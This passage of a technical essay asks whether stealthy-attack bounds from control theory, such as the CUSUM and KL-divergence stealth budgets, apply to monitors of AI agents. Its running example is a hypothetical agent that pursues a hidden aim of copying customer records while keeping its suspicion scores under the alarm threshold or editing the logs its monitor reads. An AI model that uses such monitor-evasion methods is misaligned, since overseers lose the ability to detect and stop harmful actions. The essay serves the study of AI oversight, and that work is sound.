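# Where stealthy-attack results from cyber-physical systems fail to transfer to AI agents

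## Stealthy attacks on control systems and the monitoring of AI agents

A cyber-physical system is a physical process, such as a power grid or a chemical plant, that computers control through sensors and actuators. An attacker who can alter the signals between the computers and the process can cause physical damage. The best-known case is the Stuxnet malware, which struck an Iranian nuclear facility. Operators therefore install alarms that compare sensor readings with the readings expected if the process is running normally. A stealthy attack causes damage without setting off the alarm, and control theorists have spent more than a decade proving how large that damage can get.

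AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Some companies use a second program or model, called a monitor, to watch those actions and raise an alarm or block an action that looks wrong. An agent that pursued a harmful aim slowly enough might avoid triggering the monitor for a long time. A proven upper limit on the harm it could do in that time would be very valuable, and control theory has limits of this kind. But they depend on assumptions about physical plants that an agent may not satisfy.

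### A plant and its residual

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use a chemical reactor with a heat exchanger as their test case. The state x(t) of such a plant is the list of quantities that determine what it does next, such as temperatures and concentrations. The controller's input u(t), perhaps a valve setting, moves the state, and so does random noise v(t):

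x(t+1) = F x(t) + G u(t) + v(t)

The sensors give a partial and noisy view of the state, y(t) = C x(t) + η(t), where η(t) is measurement noise. Because F, G and C are fixed matrices, the plant is linear (doubling an input doubles its effect) and time-invariant (an input has the same effect whenever it is applied).

The controller can't observe the state x(t) directly, so it runs an estimator, usually a Kalman filter, which predicts the state from the equations and corrects the prediction as readings arrive. The residual, or innovation, is r(t) = y(t) − C x̂(t), the sensor reading minus the reading predicted from the state estimate x̂(t). If the filter predicts 80.0 degrees and the thermometer reads 80.4, the residual is 0.4. When the plant is operating normally, the residuals average zero and their spread can be calculated from the equations.

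False data injection means replacing sensor readings or control signals with chosen values to mislead or damage the system. *Brief Survey on Attack Detection Methods for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tan, Guerrero and colleagues, 2020) describes the common chi-squared detector, which squares the residual, scales it by its normal spread and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. The detector checks each moment separately and misses injected data that fit the distribution of past readings. Murguia and Ruths show how a fully informed attacker would exploit this weakness. The attacker computes the residual that the true reading would have produced, cancels it and substitutes a value just under the threshold. The detector raises no alarm, but a small error enters the estimate at every step.

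### An agent and its suspicion scores

Now suppose a payments company gives an AI agent access to its production systems. The agent can run shell commands, change configuration files, deploy code, query the customer database and message the engineers, and it takes about 500 actions in a working day. Its assignment this week is to move the nightly backup to cheaper storage, but it also has a hidden aim of copying the customer records to an outside server. That aim may come from an instruction planted in a document the agent read or from the model's training, but the monitor's task is the same in both cases.

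This agent has no F, G or C, and its actions are discrete, such as granting or not granting an account access to the customer table. Instead of a residual, the monitor has a suspicion score, which estimates how likely misbehaviour is. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a language model plus a prompt. The monitor receives the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's private reasoning, and returns a score from 1 to 10 for the whole run. One of the paper's test settings resembles the payments company's problem. The agent's task is to add a storage bucket to a cloud account, and its secret task is to insert a back door with administrator rights.

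*Back to Basics* (2026) uses a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and suggests reading it as the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately, so 50 means the monitor cannot tell whether it did. Its monitor instructions cap the score at 30 for an ordinary mistake, however badly the mistake hurts the task. This kind of score measures evidence of bad intent, not the size of the harm.

Monitors also differ in when they run. Storf and colleagues score finished runs. In *HARDE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a trigger that screens each proposed action before execution and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the monitor for inspection. For the payments company, we assume that the monitor scores every proposed action from 0 to 10. The benign baseline is the distribution of those scores while the agent is honestly doing its assigned work. We assume that it averages about 2, with some honest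 actions scoring 4 or 5 because production work often involves odd-looking commands.

### How fast evidence accumulates

The usual unit of evidence for comparing alarms is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if something is wrong divided by its probability if nothing is. Suppose the payments agent changes an access permission in 1 of every 200 actions when it works honestly, and in 1 of every 20 when it is preparing to copy the records. A permission change then has a likelihood ratio of 10. Any other action has a ratio a little below 1, because it is slightly more typical of honest work. To total the evidence over many actions, we add the logarithms of their ratios. Each permission change adds 2.3, and every other action subtracts about 0.05.

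KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) is the average of that log-likelihood ratio over what the attacker actually produces:

D = Σ q(a) log( q(a) / p(a) )

where p(a) is the probability of action a under honest work and q(a) its probability under attack. For the payments agent D comes to about 0.07 per action. An alarm that fires when the total reaches 5 would then need something like 70 actions on average. If the agent cuts its permission changes to 1 in 50, D falls to about 0.013 and the climb takes nearer 400. If it keeps exactly to the honest frequencies, D is zero and this kind of evidence never builds up at all.

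*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows how weak the evidence can be at each step. It simulates a signal whose mean shifts from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, with random noise ten times larger than the shift. The change is not visible in a plot of the data. An alarm that accumulates evidence, with its threshold at 2, fires 60 steps after the change. This was a fast run. D is only 0.005 per step here, so the alarm takes a few hundred steps on average to reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch the change sooner, but on the same data it causes a false alarm at step 112.

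Two quantities describe this trade-off. The false-alarm interval is the average number of steps between alarms when nothing is wrong. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the usual design constraint, which is that this interval must be at least γ. If the payments company's engineers accept one false alarm per five-day week, γ is 2,500 actions. Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of misbehaviour to the alarm, and theorists usually use its average for the worst possible starting time.

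When the mean time to a false alarm, γ, is large, the shortest achievable average detection delay is roughly log γ / D, where D is the KL divergence, as Xie and colleagues explain. Doubling γ therefore adds little delay, while an attacker who halves D has roughly twice as long to act before being detected.

### Running a CUSUM by hand

The rule that attains this shortest delay is the CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. It keeps one running number, G, which starts at zero:

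G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + s(t) − k), with an alarm when G(t) reaches h

Here s(t) is the score at step t, k is the allowance and h is the threshold. In the textbook version, s(t) is the log-likelihood ratio, whose average is negative under honest behaviour, so k is zero. With any other score, k must be large enough to make the average of s(t) − k negative under honest behaviour. Murguia and Ruths use the squared and scaled residual as the score in their CUSUM. Its average in a healthy plant equals the number of sensors, and they prove that G stays bounded if k exceeds that number. If k is smaller, G can drift upward in a healthy plant until it triggers the alarm, whatever the value of h.

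For the payments agent, let k = 3, a little above the honest average of 2, and h = 8. The first three actions below are honest. The agent's concealed aim begins to affect its actions at step 4.

| Step | Action | Score s | s − k | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the backup job's configuration | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | Restarts a stalled test server | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | Runs the test suite | 1 | −2 | 0 |
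| 4 | Gives the backup account access to the customer table | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | Adds a second storage destination | 4 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | Shortens log retention | 6 | +3 | 6 |
| 7 | Starts the backup job by hand | 5 | +2 | 8 (alarm) |

No action scored above 6, so a rule that flagged only single scores of 7 or more would have flagged none of them. The CUSUM fires at step 7, a detection delay of three steps. Because it resets at zero, the legitimate but odd-looking restart at step 2 has no effect after step 3, and a long stretch of blameless work cannot offset later suspicious actions.

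Whether the CUSUM raises an alarm depends heavily on its settings. With k = 4, the same seven scores raise G only to 4, which is too low to trigger an alarm. An agent can also keep G at zero indefinitely by holding every score at 3 or below. This is the CUSUM equivalent of the attack that stays just under the chi-squared threshold.

### Why the control results look attractive here

Both settings have a patient adversary. An attacker on a plant can hold a small bias for weeks, and change-detection theorists now study such adversaries directly, as in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running AI agent whose steps could each look acceptable while together leading to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI responded by having its monitor examine the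 whole run. An alarm that adds up weak evidence is the natural tool against such an adversary, and control theory has decades of results on these alarms.

False alarms also limit operators of both control systems and AI agents. Storf and colleagues expect covert misbehaviour to be rare, so even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm the people who check its alerts. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or fewer than one per 10,000 runs. Many of these alerts came from the company's own deliberate tests.

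The biggest attraction of these results may be their generality. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) defines stealthiness without reference to any particular detector and connects it to KL divergence. The attacker has a stealth budget ε, the largest KL divergence per step it allows itself, and the theorems bound the damage it can do within that budget. KL divergence is defined for probability distributions in general, not only for those of physical sensor readings. If the bound carried over to AI agents, it would hold for any monitor, whether a chi-squared test, a language model or something not yet built.

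Researchers have already applied the detection methods used in control systems to language-model output. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, turns each step of an agent's run into a few dozen numbers, trains a small network on healthy runs to predict the next step, and feeds the prediction error, in effect a residual, to a CUSUM. On runs with injected faults, accumulating errors helped more when the run continued for longer after the fault. The monitor's detection rate was 0.09 higher than that of a simpler monitor without memory when at most three steps remained after the fault began, and 0.40 higher when nine or more did. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a CUSUM to detect the point at which a model's text starts to contain fabrications. With detectors matched on false-alarm interval, accumulating the scores cut the delay by 4.5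 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 7.1. Neither experiment included an opponent trying to stay below the alarm threshold, so the results support the detection calculations but do not test the limits on how much damage a stealthy attacker can do.

A survey of robots and vehicles that language models help to steer, where the two fields meet, also gives reason for doubt. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that neither the cyber-physical view nor the language-model view alone explains many of these systems' failures.

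Whether a ceiling on damage carries over to AI agents depends on the assumptions in its proof, which vary between papers. Bai and colleagues assume a linear, time-invariant plant, Gaussian noise whose distribution never changes, and an attacker who knows the plant's equations. They measure damage as a weighted squared error in the controller's predictions. Murguia and Ruths also give the attacker knowledge of the detector and control of every sensor. Bounded compromise, the assumption that an attacker controls at most a fixed number of sensors or agents, comes from a separate group of results on recovering the truth from the uncompromised ones.

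| Assumption | What the guarantee uses it for |
|---|---|
| Known linear dynamics | Subtracting everything predictable from a reading, so that the residual holds only noise and the attack, and tracing how an injected error spreads through the plant |
| Stationary noise | Fixing one distribution for normal behaviour, so that a threshold chosen once keeps the same false-alarm interval γ |
| Harm that grows smoothly with deviation | Turning a limit on how far the data can stray from normal into a limit on damage |
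| An attacker who knows the detector | Making the ceiling a worst case, which no better-informed attacker can exceed |
| Bounded compromise | Keeping enough honest sensors or agents to reconstruct the truth and expose the false reports |

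## What the control-theory theorems prove, and where each assumption enters

The oldest of these results concerns a power grid at a single moment, with no dynamics at all. A grid operator reads many meters and infers the state of the network, such as the voltage angle at each substation, from the equation

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x the state, e the meter noise and H a known matrix. The grid has more meters than unknowns, so the readings check one another. The operator finds the state x̂ that fits them best by least squares and treats a large residual, z − Hx̂, as a sign of bad data.

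Liu, Ning and Reiter, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009, with a longer version in 2011), showed how an attacker who knows H can get past this check. The attacker chooses the error c that it wants in the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual equals the old one:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

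An example grid has two unknown angles and three meters, which measure the first angle, the second angle, and the first angle minus the second. The readings are 10.1, 6.0 and 3.8. The best-fit angles are 10.0 and 6.1, with residuals of 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. An attacker who wants the first angle to look 3 units too high adds 3 to the first and third readings. The estimate becomes 13.0 and 6.1, and the residuals don't change. If the attacker had added 3 to only the first reading, each residual would have been 11 times as large.

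This argument holds for any c, so the static check does not limit the damage. Because the model is linear, the attacker can add the same Hc whatever the true state is. But the attacker needs write access to every meter that Hc changes, which is two of the three in the example.

A Kalman filter is harder to mislead than a static estimator, because a sudden jump in the measurements can stand out against its prediction. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) explains that false data must change over time to stay stealthy in a dynamical system. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) proves that a detector that uses the grid's dynamics rules out more attacks than a static one, possibly with fewer meters.

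### The plant and the attacker in Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta

Bai and colleagues place the attacker on the control channel, where it replaces the controller's signal u(t) with its own before the signal reaches the plant. The attacker does not alter the sensor readings. They assume that the process and measurement noise are Gaussian and independent from step to step, and that the Kalman filter has run long enough for its accuracy to settle. Without an attack, the residuals are then independent draws from a fixed Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ.

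The attacker knows the plant's equations, the noise statistics and the signal the controller meant to send. It has perfect memory, but it does not know the noise values. A further assumption is that the plant has no "invariant zeros", which rules out a kind of hidden motion described below.

The paper defines two grades of stealth. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess, meaning that the probability of a correct alarm never exceeds the probability of a false one. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps its chance of missing the attack below a fixed level can reduce its false-alarm probability faster than roughly e^(−εk) over k steps. With ε = 0.01, that probability can fall to about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000, after a thousand steps, so an ε-stealthy attack can eventually become obvious.

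Theorem 1 of the paper expresses both grades of stealth in terms of KL divergence. An attack is strictly stealthy exactly when the divergence between attacked and normal readings is zero for sequences of every length. If an attack is ε-stealthy, its long-run divergence per step is at most ε. Staying below ε is also enough for ε-stealth if the attacked readings are ergodic, meaning that averages over one long run match the underlying probabilities.

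Bai and colleagues state the "must" half for all attacks, ergodic or not, but it fails for an attacker who tosses a coin once, does nothing on heads and attacks violently on tails. A detector that has to flag 90% of these runs must flag at least 80% of the heads runs. Those runs are identical to normal operation, so the detector's false-alarm probability never drops below 80%. By the paper's definition this attack is ε-stealthy for every ε, yet its KL divergence and average damage can be as large as the attacker likes. Defining the stealth budget directly as a limit on KL divergence per step removes the problem, and the ceiling then holds without ergodicity.

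The divergence per step has two parts. One measures how far the distribution of a single residual has moved from its distribution under normal operation, and the other measures how well past residuals predict the next one. A slow, steady push on the plant can leave each residual looking normal on its own but make it predictable from earlier ones, which increases the second part. The chi-squared detector ignores that part.

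### The ceiling and the three steps behind it

The ceiling that Bai and colleagues prove limits the weighted squared prediction error. Let P be the covariance of the state-prediction error in a healthy plant, and let W = CᵀΣ⁻¹C, which weights each error by how accurate that prediction normally is. The healthy level of error is tr(PW), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Theorem 7 states that, for every ε-stealthy attack on a plant with N sensor outputs,

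average weighted error ≤ tr(PW) + (δ(ε/N) − 1) N

where δ(x) is the solution of δ = 2x + 1 + log δ that is at least 1. The proof has three steps, and each draws on different assumptions.

1. **Readings to residuals.** Anyone who knows the plant can turn the readings into residuals and back again without losing information, so both have the same KL divergence. The healthy residuals are independent Gaussian draws. *Assumptions: known linear dynamics and stationary Gaussian noise.*

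2. **KL divergence to residual size.** Let s be the mean square of the attacked residuals, scaled so that its healthy value is 1. Among all distributions with a given mean square, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, which makes it the cheapest disguise. Whatever distribution the attacker chooses, its divergence per step is at least (N/2)(s − 1 − log s). A budget of ε therefore forces s ≤ δ(ε/N). *Assumption: Gaussian noise in the healthy plant. The attacked data can have any distribution.*

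3. **Residual size to damage.** The attacked residual is C(x − x̂) + η, the prediction error plus the current measurement noise. The attacker could not anticipate that noise, so the two terms are independent and their mean squares add. Subtracting the known noise leaves the damage. *Assumptions: linear sensors that the attacker has not corrupted, noise the attacker cannot foresee, and damage measured as squared error.*

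### Numbers for a plant with one sensor

With a single sensor, the second step compares two bell curves of different widths. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) gives the KL divergence between them as ½(r − ln r − 1), where r is the ratio of their variances. Setting this equal to ε gives the equation for δ.

For ε = 0.01, the solution is δ ≈ 1.21. The attacker can raise the variance of the residual by 21%, which raises its standard deviation by about 10%. If a thermometer's healthy residual has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the attack adds at most 0.053 to the mean squared error, equivalent to an extra random error of about 0.23 degrees. With a false-alarm interval of 2,500 steps, the attacker has roughly 780 steps before the alarm, according to the delay formula log γ / D.

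| Stealth budget ε | Extra error, δ(ε) − 1 | Approximation 2√ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 2.00 |

For small ε, the extra error is close to 2√ε, because δ − 1 − log δ is close to (δ − 1)²/2. The square root favours the attacker, since cutting the budget ε by a factor of 100 cuts the extra error by only a factor of 10. With N sensors, the total is about 2√(Nε), so the same budget adds more total error when the attacker can spread it over many readings. For large ε, the ceiling on the extra error rises by about 2 for each unit of ε.

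At ε = 0 the equation gives δ = 1 and the ceiling equals the healthy error, so a strictly stealthy attacker does no harm on this plant. This follows from the third step. If the residuals keep their usual distribution, they also keep their usual mean square. The noise contributes the same amount to it as before, so the prediction error cannot increase.

An attacker can reach this ceiling in many plants. In a right-invertible plant, an attacker who controls the inputs can produce any desired pattern at the sensors. Bai and colleagues construct the most damaging attack on such a plant as follows. The attacker draws independent Gaussian noise with covariance (δ − 1)Σ, works backwards through the plant's equations to find the input that would produce it, and adds that input to u(t). The residuals are still Gaussian and independent, but their covariance is slightly larger. The divergence is exactly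 ε per step, and the damage equals the ceiling. When a plant has more outputs than inputs, the attacker can't shape the residuals as freely. In the paper's example with three outputs and two inputs, the best attack they constructed came fairly close to the ceiling but did not reach it.

### Harm when the attacker rewrites the data

The result that strict stealth is harmless assumes that the attack is on the control channel. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation*, study a sensor that computes its own residual and sends it to a remote estimator. The attacker intercepts each residual and reverses its sign. This doesn't change a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, and the residuals stay independent, so the KL divergence between the original and altered residuals is zero. But the estimator now makes every correction in the wrong direction.

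The formula gives the increase in mean squared error for a plant with one state and one sensor. If the state is multiplied by 0.8 at each step and the process and sensor noise both have variance 1, the error rises to about 5.1 times its value without the attack. Even so, no detector that sees only the transmitted residuals can do better than guessing. The third step of the proof fails because the residual no longer contains the true prediction error.

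The payments company's monitor has uncorrupted readings if it takes commands and outputs directly from the operating system. If it reads a log that the agent can edit, the agent can corrupt its readings, just as an attacker can corrupt the distant estimator's.

### Harm that never reaches the sensors

Invariant zeros provide a way to do harm even when every sensor is honest. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) describes a zero-dynamics attack as an actuator signal that causes no response at the plant's output. A small example has two states, of which the sensor reads only the first. The attacker's signal a(t) enters both:

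x₁(t+1) = x₂(t) + a(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) − 0.7 a(t)

If the attacker sets a(t) = −x₂(t), the measured state x₁ stays at zero while x₂ grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 at each step. Starting from 0.01, x₂ passes 90 after 50 steps. The plant is stable, and without the attack x₂ would halve at every step.

The defender sees the output a healthy plant would have produced if x₂ had started at zero. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) therefore classes such attacks as undetectable when the defender has no separate knowledge of the initial state. For plants without noise, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo proved in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) that an attack is undetectable if and only if it excites only these zero dynamics. The attacker needs no knowledge of the noise to carry out such an attack.

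Bai and colleagues exclude such plants by assumption. Without that assumption, their inequality still would not measure the damage, because it includes only errors in the predicted sensor readings, and the predictions of x₁ remain accurate throughout. The assumption rules out plants where harm can build up without affecting the damage measure.

### Unstable plants and false sensor readings

An unstable plant moves further and further from its set point without constant correction, like a pole balanced on a fingertip. Work on linear plants that began with Mo and Sinopoli showed that if an attacker corrupts the sensors of an unstable plant, stealthy errors can grow without limit. According to Khazraei and Pajic's summary of these results, if the noise is Gaussian and every sensor is compromised, instability is enough for a large attack to get past a chi-squared detector. If the noise is bounded,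 such an attack exists if and only if the plant is unstable.

Suppose a plant has one state, which grows by 10% per step when the controller does nothing, and the process and measurement noise each have variance 1. The attacker subtracts s(t) from the sensor reading, where s starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% per step. The false state, x − s, obeys the same equation as the true one, so the controller steers it towards zero and the residuals look normal. The true state drifts away by s(t), which reaches 138 after 100 steps. The only evidence is the initial jump of 0.01, and the filter's corrections soon erase its effect. The KL divergence of the whole attack is about 0.00002, however long the attack lasts.

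The error becomes unlimited when the attacker can both start runaway growth and hide it. Instability alone does not cause this. Bai and colleagues' ceiling still holds for one of their example plants, in which some states double at every step, because uncompromised sensors reveal the growth.

Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, turn this into a test for a particular plant. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for a stealthy attack on chosen inputs and sensors to destabilise the plant, and they bound the damage when no such attack can. Their definition of "strictly stealthy" is narrower than that of Bai and colleagues because it requires the attack to leave the residual itself unchanged at every step. The sign reversal preserves the residual's distribution but changes its values, so it meets only Bai and colleagues'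 definition.

### Nonlinear plants and cameras

Khazraei and Pajic extend the sensor attack to nonlinear plants. The attacker again presents readings from a false state, and the offset between the true and false states follows the plant's own unstable motion. They prove that the true state can move arbitrarily far while the attack stays arbitrarily close to undetectable if two conditions hold. The plant with its controller must be stable, so that two runs with different starting points converge. The plant without feedback must be unstable, so that some nearby starting points lead to paths that separate without limit. A smaller initial offset makes the attack harder to detect, and the only disadvantage to the attacker is that the attack takes longer.

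In the general nonlinear case, the attacker must know the true state and the control input. For a linear plant, it needs to know only F and C. The attack also requires some noise in the plant, because without it even a tiny change to the readings would be detectable.

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, replace some of the sensors with a camera and a neural network that infers the state from the image. The attacker must then supply the image the camera would have taken in the false state. The theorems assume that such an image exists and do not show how to produce it. In simulation, the authors trained a network on 500 images of an inverted pendulum, and also trained a controller that acted directly on the pixels. Starting with an offset of 0.001, the attack drove the pendulum into the unsafe region. The residual stayed at its normal level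 when the attacker's estimate of the state was accurate to within 0.05, and became more noticeable as that estimate got worse.

A controller that quickly returns the plant to its set point makes these attacks easier to hide, because it also quickly removes the traces of the initial offset. A less accurate vision network could weaken the attacker's guarantee of stealth, but it would also make the plant perform worse when there is no attack.

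### A budget per step and a budget for the whole attack

Khazraei and his co-authors also use a different definition of stealth. They cap the gap g between a detector's probability of a correct alarm and its probability of a false alarm, at every moment after the attack begins. An attack satisfies the cap if its total KL divergence stays within

D(total) ≤ log( 1 / (1 − g²) )

For g = 0.1, the total budget is almost exactly 0.01. An attack with a budget of 0.01 per step can use that up in one step and reach 10 after a thousand. Both papers note that an attack within a per-step budget leaves growing evidence and that a detector may eventually find it. An attack within a total budget may never give a detector more than the fixed advantage g. The attack on the plant that grows by 10% per step has a total of 0.00002, which keeps g below half a percentage point forever.

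On the plant that Bai and colleagues study, a total budget would greatly restrict the attacker. The second part of their proof holds for any finite number of time steps k, so with one sensor, a total budget T allows an average extra error of about 2√(T/k) per step. This average approaches zero as k increases, but the sum over all steps still grows as 2√(Tk). With T = 0.01, the sum after 10,000 steps is at most about 20, compared with about 2,100 for a budget of 0.01 per step. A total budget gives strong protection when the attacker cannot alter the sensor readings, but almost none when the plant is unstable and the attacker controls its sensors.

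### Which assumptions carry the guarantee

Several of the assumptions are not essential. Right-invertibility determines whether an attacker can reach the ceiling, but the ceiling holds without it. Assuming that the Kalman filter has settled simplifies the notation, and Bai and colleagues allow any control law. Their ceiling also covers attackers with different amounts of information about the state, because the worst attack uses only the intended control input. What an attacker must know about a learned monitor is a separate question.

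Linearity provides the exact constants, but the essential requirement in the third step is that a change in the state produces a change of known minimum size in the readings. A sensor with a nonlinear response could also meet that requirement. Like the linear attacks, the nonlinear attacks above succeed because the readings are false and the plant is unstable.

The ceiling on damage depends on the Gaussian assumption. Extreme readings are so improbable under a Gaussian distribution that causing them even rarely quickly uses up the attacker's budget. Suppose instead that, in a healthy plant, the probability density of a reading of size M fell only as 1/M⁴. An attacker could then cause an excursion of size M with a probability of about ε/(4 log M) per step and stay within its budget. The mean squared damage would be about εM²/(4 log M), which grows without limit as M increases. The ceiling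 holds only if normal behaviour has thin tails that stay the same over time, so that the defender can know them. The same calculation applies when a single discrete action can be catastrophic.

The guarantee's remaining assumptions concern the link between harm and data. The attacker must not be able to rewrite what the detector reads or predict the noise in it, and harm must not build up in a part of the system that leaves the readings unchanged. The harm must also be the kind the theorem measures. Bai and colleagues measure squared prediction error, which is large only when the residuals are large. For the payments agent, the harm is a copy of the customer table on an outside server, and no equation relates the size of that harm to the monitor's suspicion scores.

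## Detection delay when harm cannot be undone

The total harm from an attack depends on the damage the attacker does at each step and the number of steps before the alarm. Bai and colleagues' ceiling limits the damage per step. Quickest-detection theory limits the number of steps, but its main guarantees are about the average delay.

### The shortest possible average delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, treated detection as a worst-case problem in which misbehaviour can start at any step, after any history of honest observations. The defender tries to minimise the average delay in the worst of these cases for a given false-alarm interval γ. For a CUSUM, the worst case is an attack that starts when the running total G is at zero, because G then has to climb all the way to the threshold.

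Lorden proved the log γ / D limit on this worst-case delay for large γ and showed that the CUSUM comes close to it. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that the CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ. The log γ comes from the threshold. From any given starting point, honest data have at most a 1 in γ chance of ever pushing the evidence up to log γ, so setting the threshold there keeps false alarms far enough apart.

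Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. If the payments company accepted one false alarm per working year instead of one per week, γ would be 50 times as large. With D at 0.07, as in the earlier example, the delay would grow by log 50 / 0.07, or about 55 actions, which is about an hour's work at 500 actions a day.

The theorems assume independent observations, and computing the CUSUM requires knowing both the honest and the attacked distributions. The theorems also assume that the attacked distribution stays the same when the defender changes γ, but an attacker who knows γ has good reason to change that distribution in response.

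### An attacker who adapts to the false-alarm limit

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who makes its deviation smaller as γ grows. The defender watches a Brownian motion, which is the continuous-time version of a running total of random noise. Without an attack it has no trend, and during an attack it drifts upward by μ per unit of time. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one unit of time, so D is μ²/2. For a CUSUM with threshold h, the false-alarm interval and the average delay have exact formulas:

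γ = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1)

The defender solves the first equation for h, and the second then gives the delay. The paper defines damage as the drift multiplied by the delay. For γ = 1,000,000, the formulas give these results:

| Drift μ | Threshold h | Average delay | Damage | Delay predicted by log γ / D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1 | 24 | 24 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 1,500 | 150 | 2,800 |
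| 0.01 | 4.0 | 60,500 | 605 | 276,000 |
| 0.003 | 2.0 | 256,000 | 767 | 3.1 million |
| 0.001 | 0.86 | 564,000 | 564 | 28 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 937,000 | 94 | 2.8 billion |

Lorden's formula works for large drifts, but for small ones it gives delays far longer than γ. Actual delays can't be that long, because an alarm that goes off about once in a million steps of honest work will also go off by chance during an attack.

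Ramtin and colleagues prove that the delay follows one of three patterns as γ grows, depending on what happens to γμ²:

- If γμ² grows without limit, the delay is about (2/μ²) log(γμ²), which is a vanishing fraction of γ.
- If γμ² settles at a positive constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ. For a constant of 1, the fraction is 56%.
- If γμ² shrinks to zero, the delay approaches γ itself, and the alarm is no more likely to go off during an attack than during honest work.

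The paper calls an attacker covert when the delay is proportional to γ, which happens unless γμ² grows without limit. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* proves the same three patterns for separate observations, with the product of γ and the KL divergence in place of γμ². The proof requires the CUSUM's overshoot of its threshold to vanish, which the paper verifies for Gaussian and exponential data. The correction is large even for modest γ. For the thermometer attack with ε = 0.01 and γ = 2,500, log γ / D gives a delay of 780 steps, while the discrete-time formula gives about 230.

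The damage is largest when the drift is of order 1/√γ, and the maximum is of order √γ. In the Brownian model, the exact formulas give a maximum of about 0.77√γ at a drift of about 3.3/√γ, for every γ. This is why the highest damage in the table is at a drift of 0.003 rather than 0.001.

If the payments company makes false alarms 50 times rarer, the delay grows by 55 actions when the attacker's behaviour is fixed, but an attacker who adapts can do about seven times as much damage, because √50 is about 7. The real figure could be worse, since these formulas assume a CUSUM designed for exactly the drift the attacker chose. A defender who has to guess the drift will usually take longer to detect the attack.

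The discrete-time paper also considers damage per step equal to the KL divergence raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1, and finds that the maximum total damage is of order γ^(1−ρ). The drift corresponds to ρ = ½, as does Bai and colleagues' squared error at small budgets, because it grows as 2√ε. If ρ is close to zero, a tiny deviation does almost as much harm per step as a large one, and the maximum total damage grows almost in proportion to γ.

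### One irreversible act

All these measures treat harm as a rate multiplied by a time. That works for stealing water or for a false reading that slowly spoils a product, where halving the time to an alarm halves the loss. The payments agent does no harm until it starts the job that copies the customer table to an outside server. After that, the company can't get the data back, so the harm is the same whether the alarm comes one step later or a thousand.

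Mean detection delay does not limit harm that cannot be undone. In Lorden's definition, an alarm at the first abnormal observation has a delay of one step, the smallest possible. If the monitor observes actions only after they have run, and the first abnormal action is the harmful one, even this alarm is too late to prevent the harm.

In the CUSUM example worked by hand, the alarm fired at step 7, when the payments agent started the backup job. A monitor that scores proposed actions and can hold them would stop the job before it runs. With the same scores, threshold and three-step delay, a monitor that reads a log of completed actions would raise the alarm when the table is already being sent out.

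An average also doesn't show how much the delays vary. Suppose a steady alarm always fires 10 steps after misbehaviour starts, while an erratic alarm fires after 1 step in 95% of attacks and after 181 steps in the other 5%. Both have an average delay of 10 steps. If the irreversible act comes at step 5, the steady alarm never prevents it and the erratic alarm prevents it 95% of the time. If the act comes at step 20, the steady alarm always prevents it and the erratic alarm fails in 5% of attacks.

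### Deadlines in place of averages

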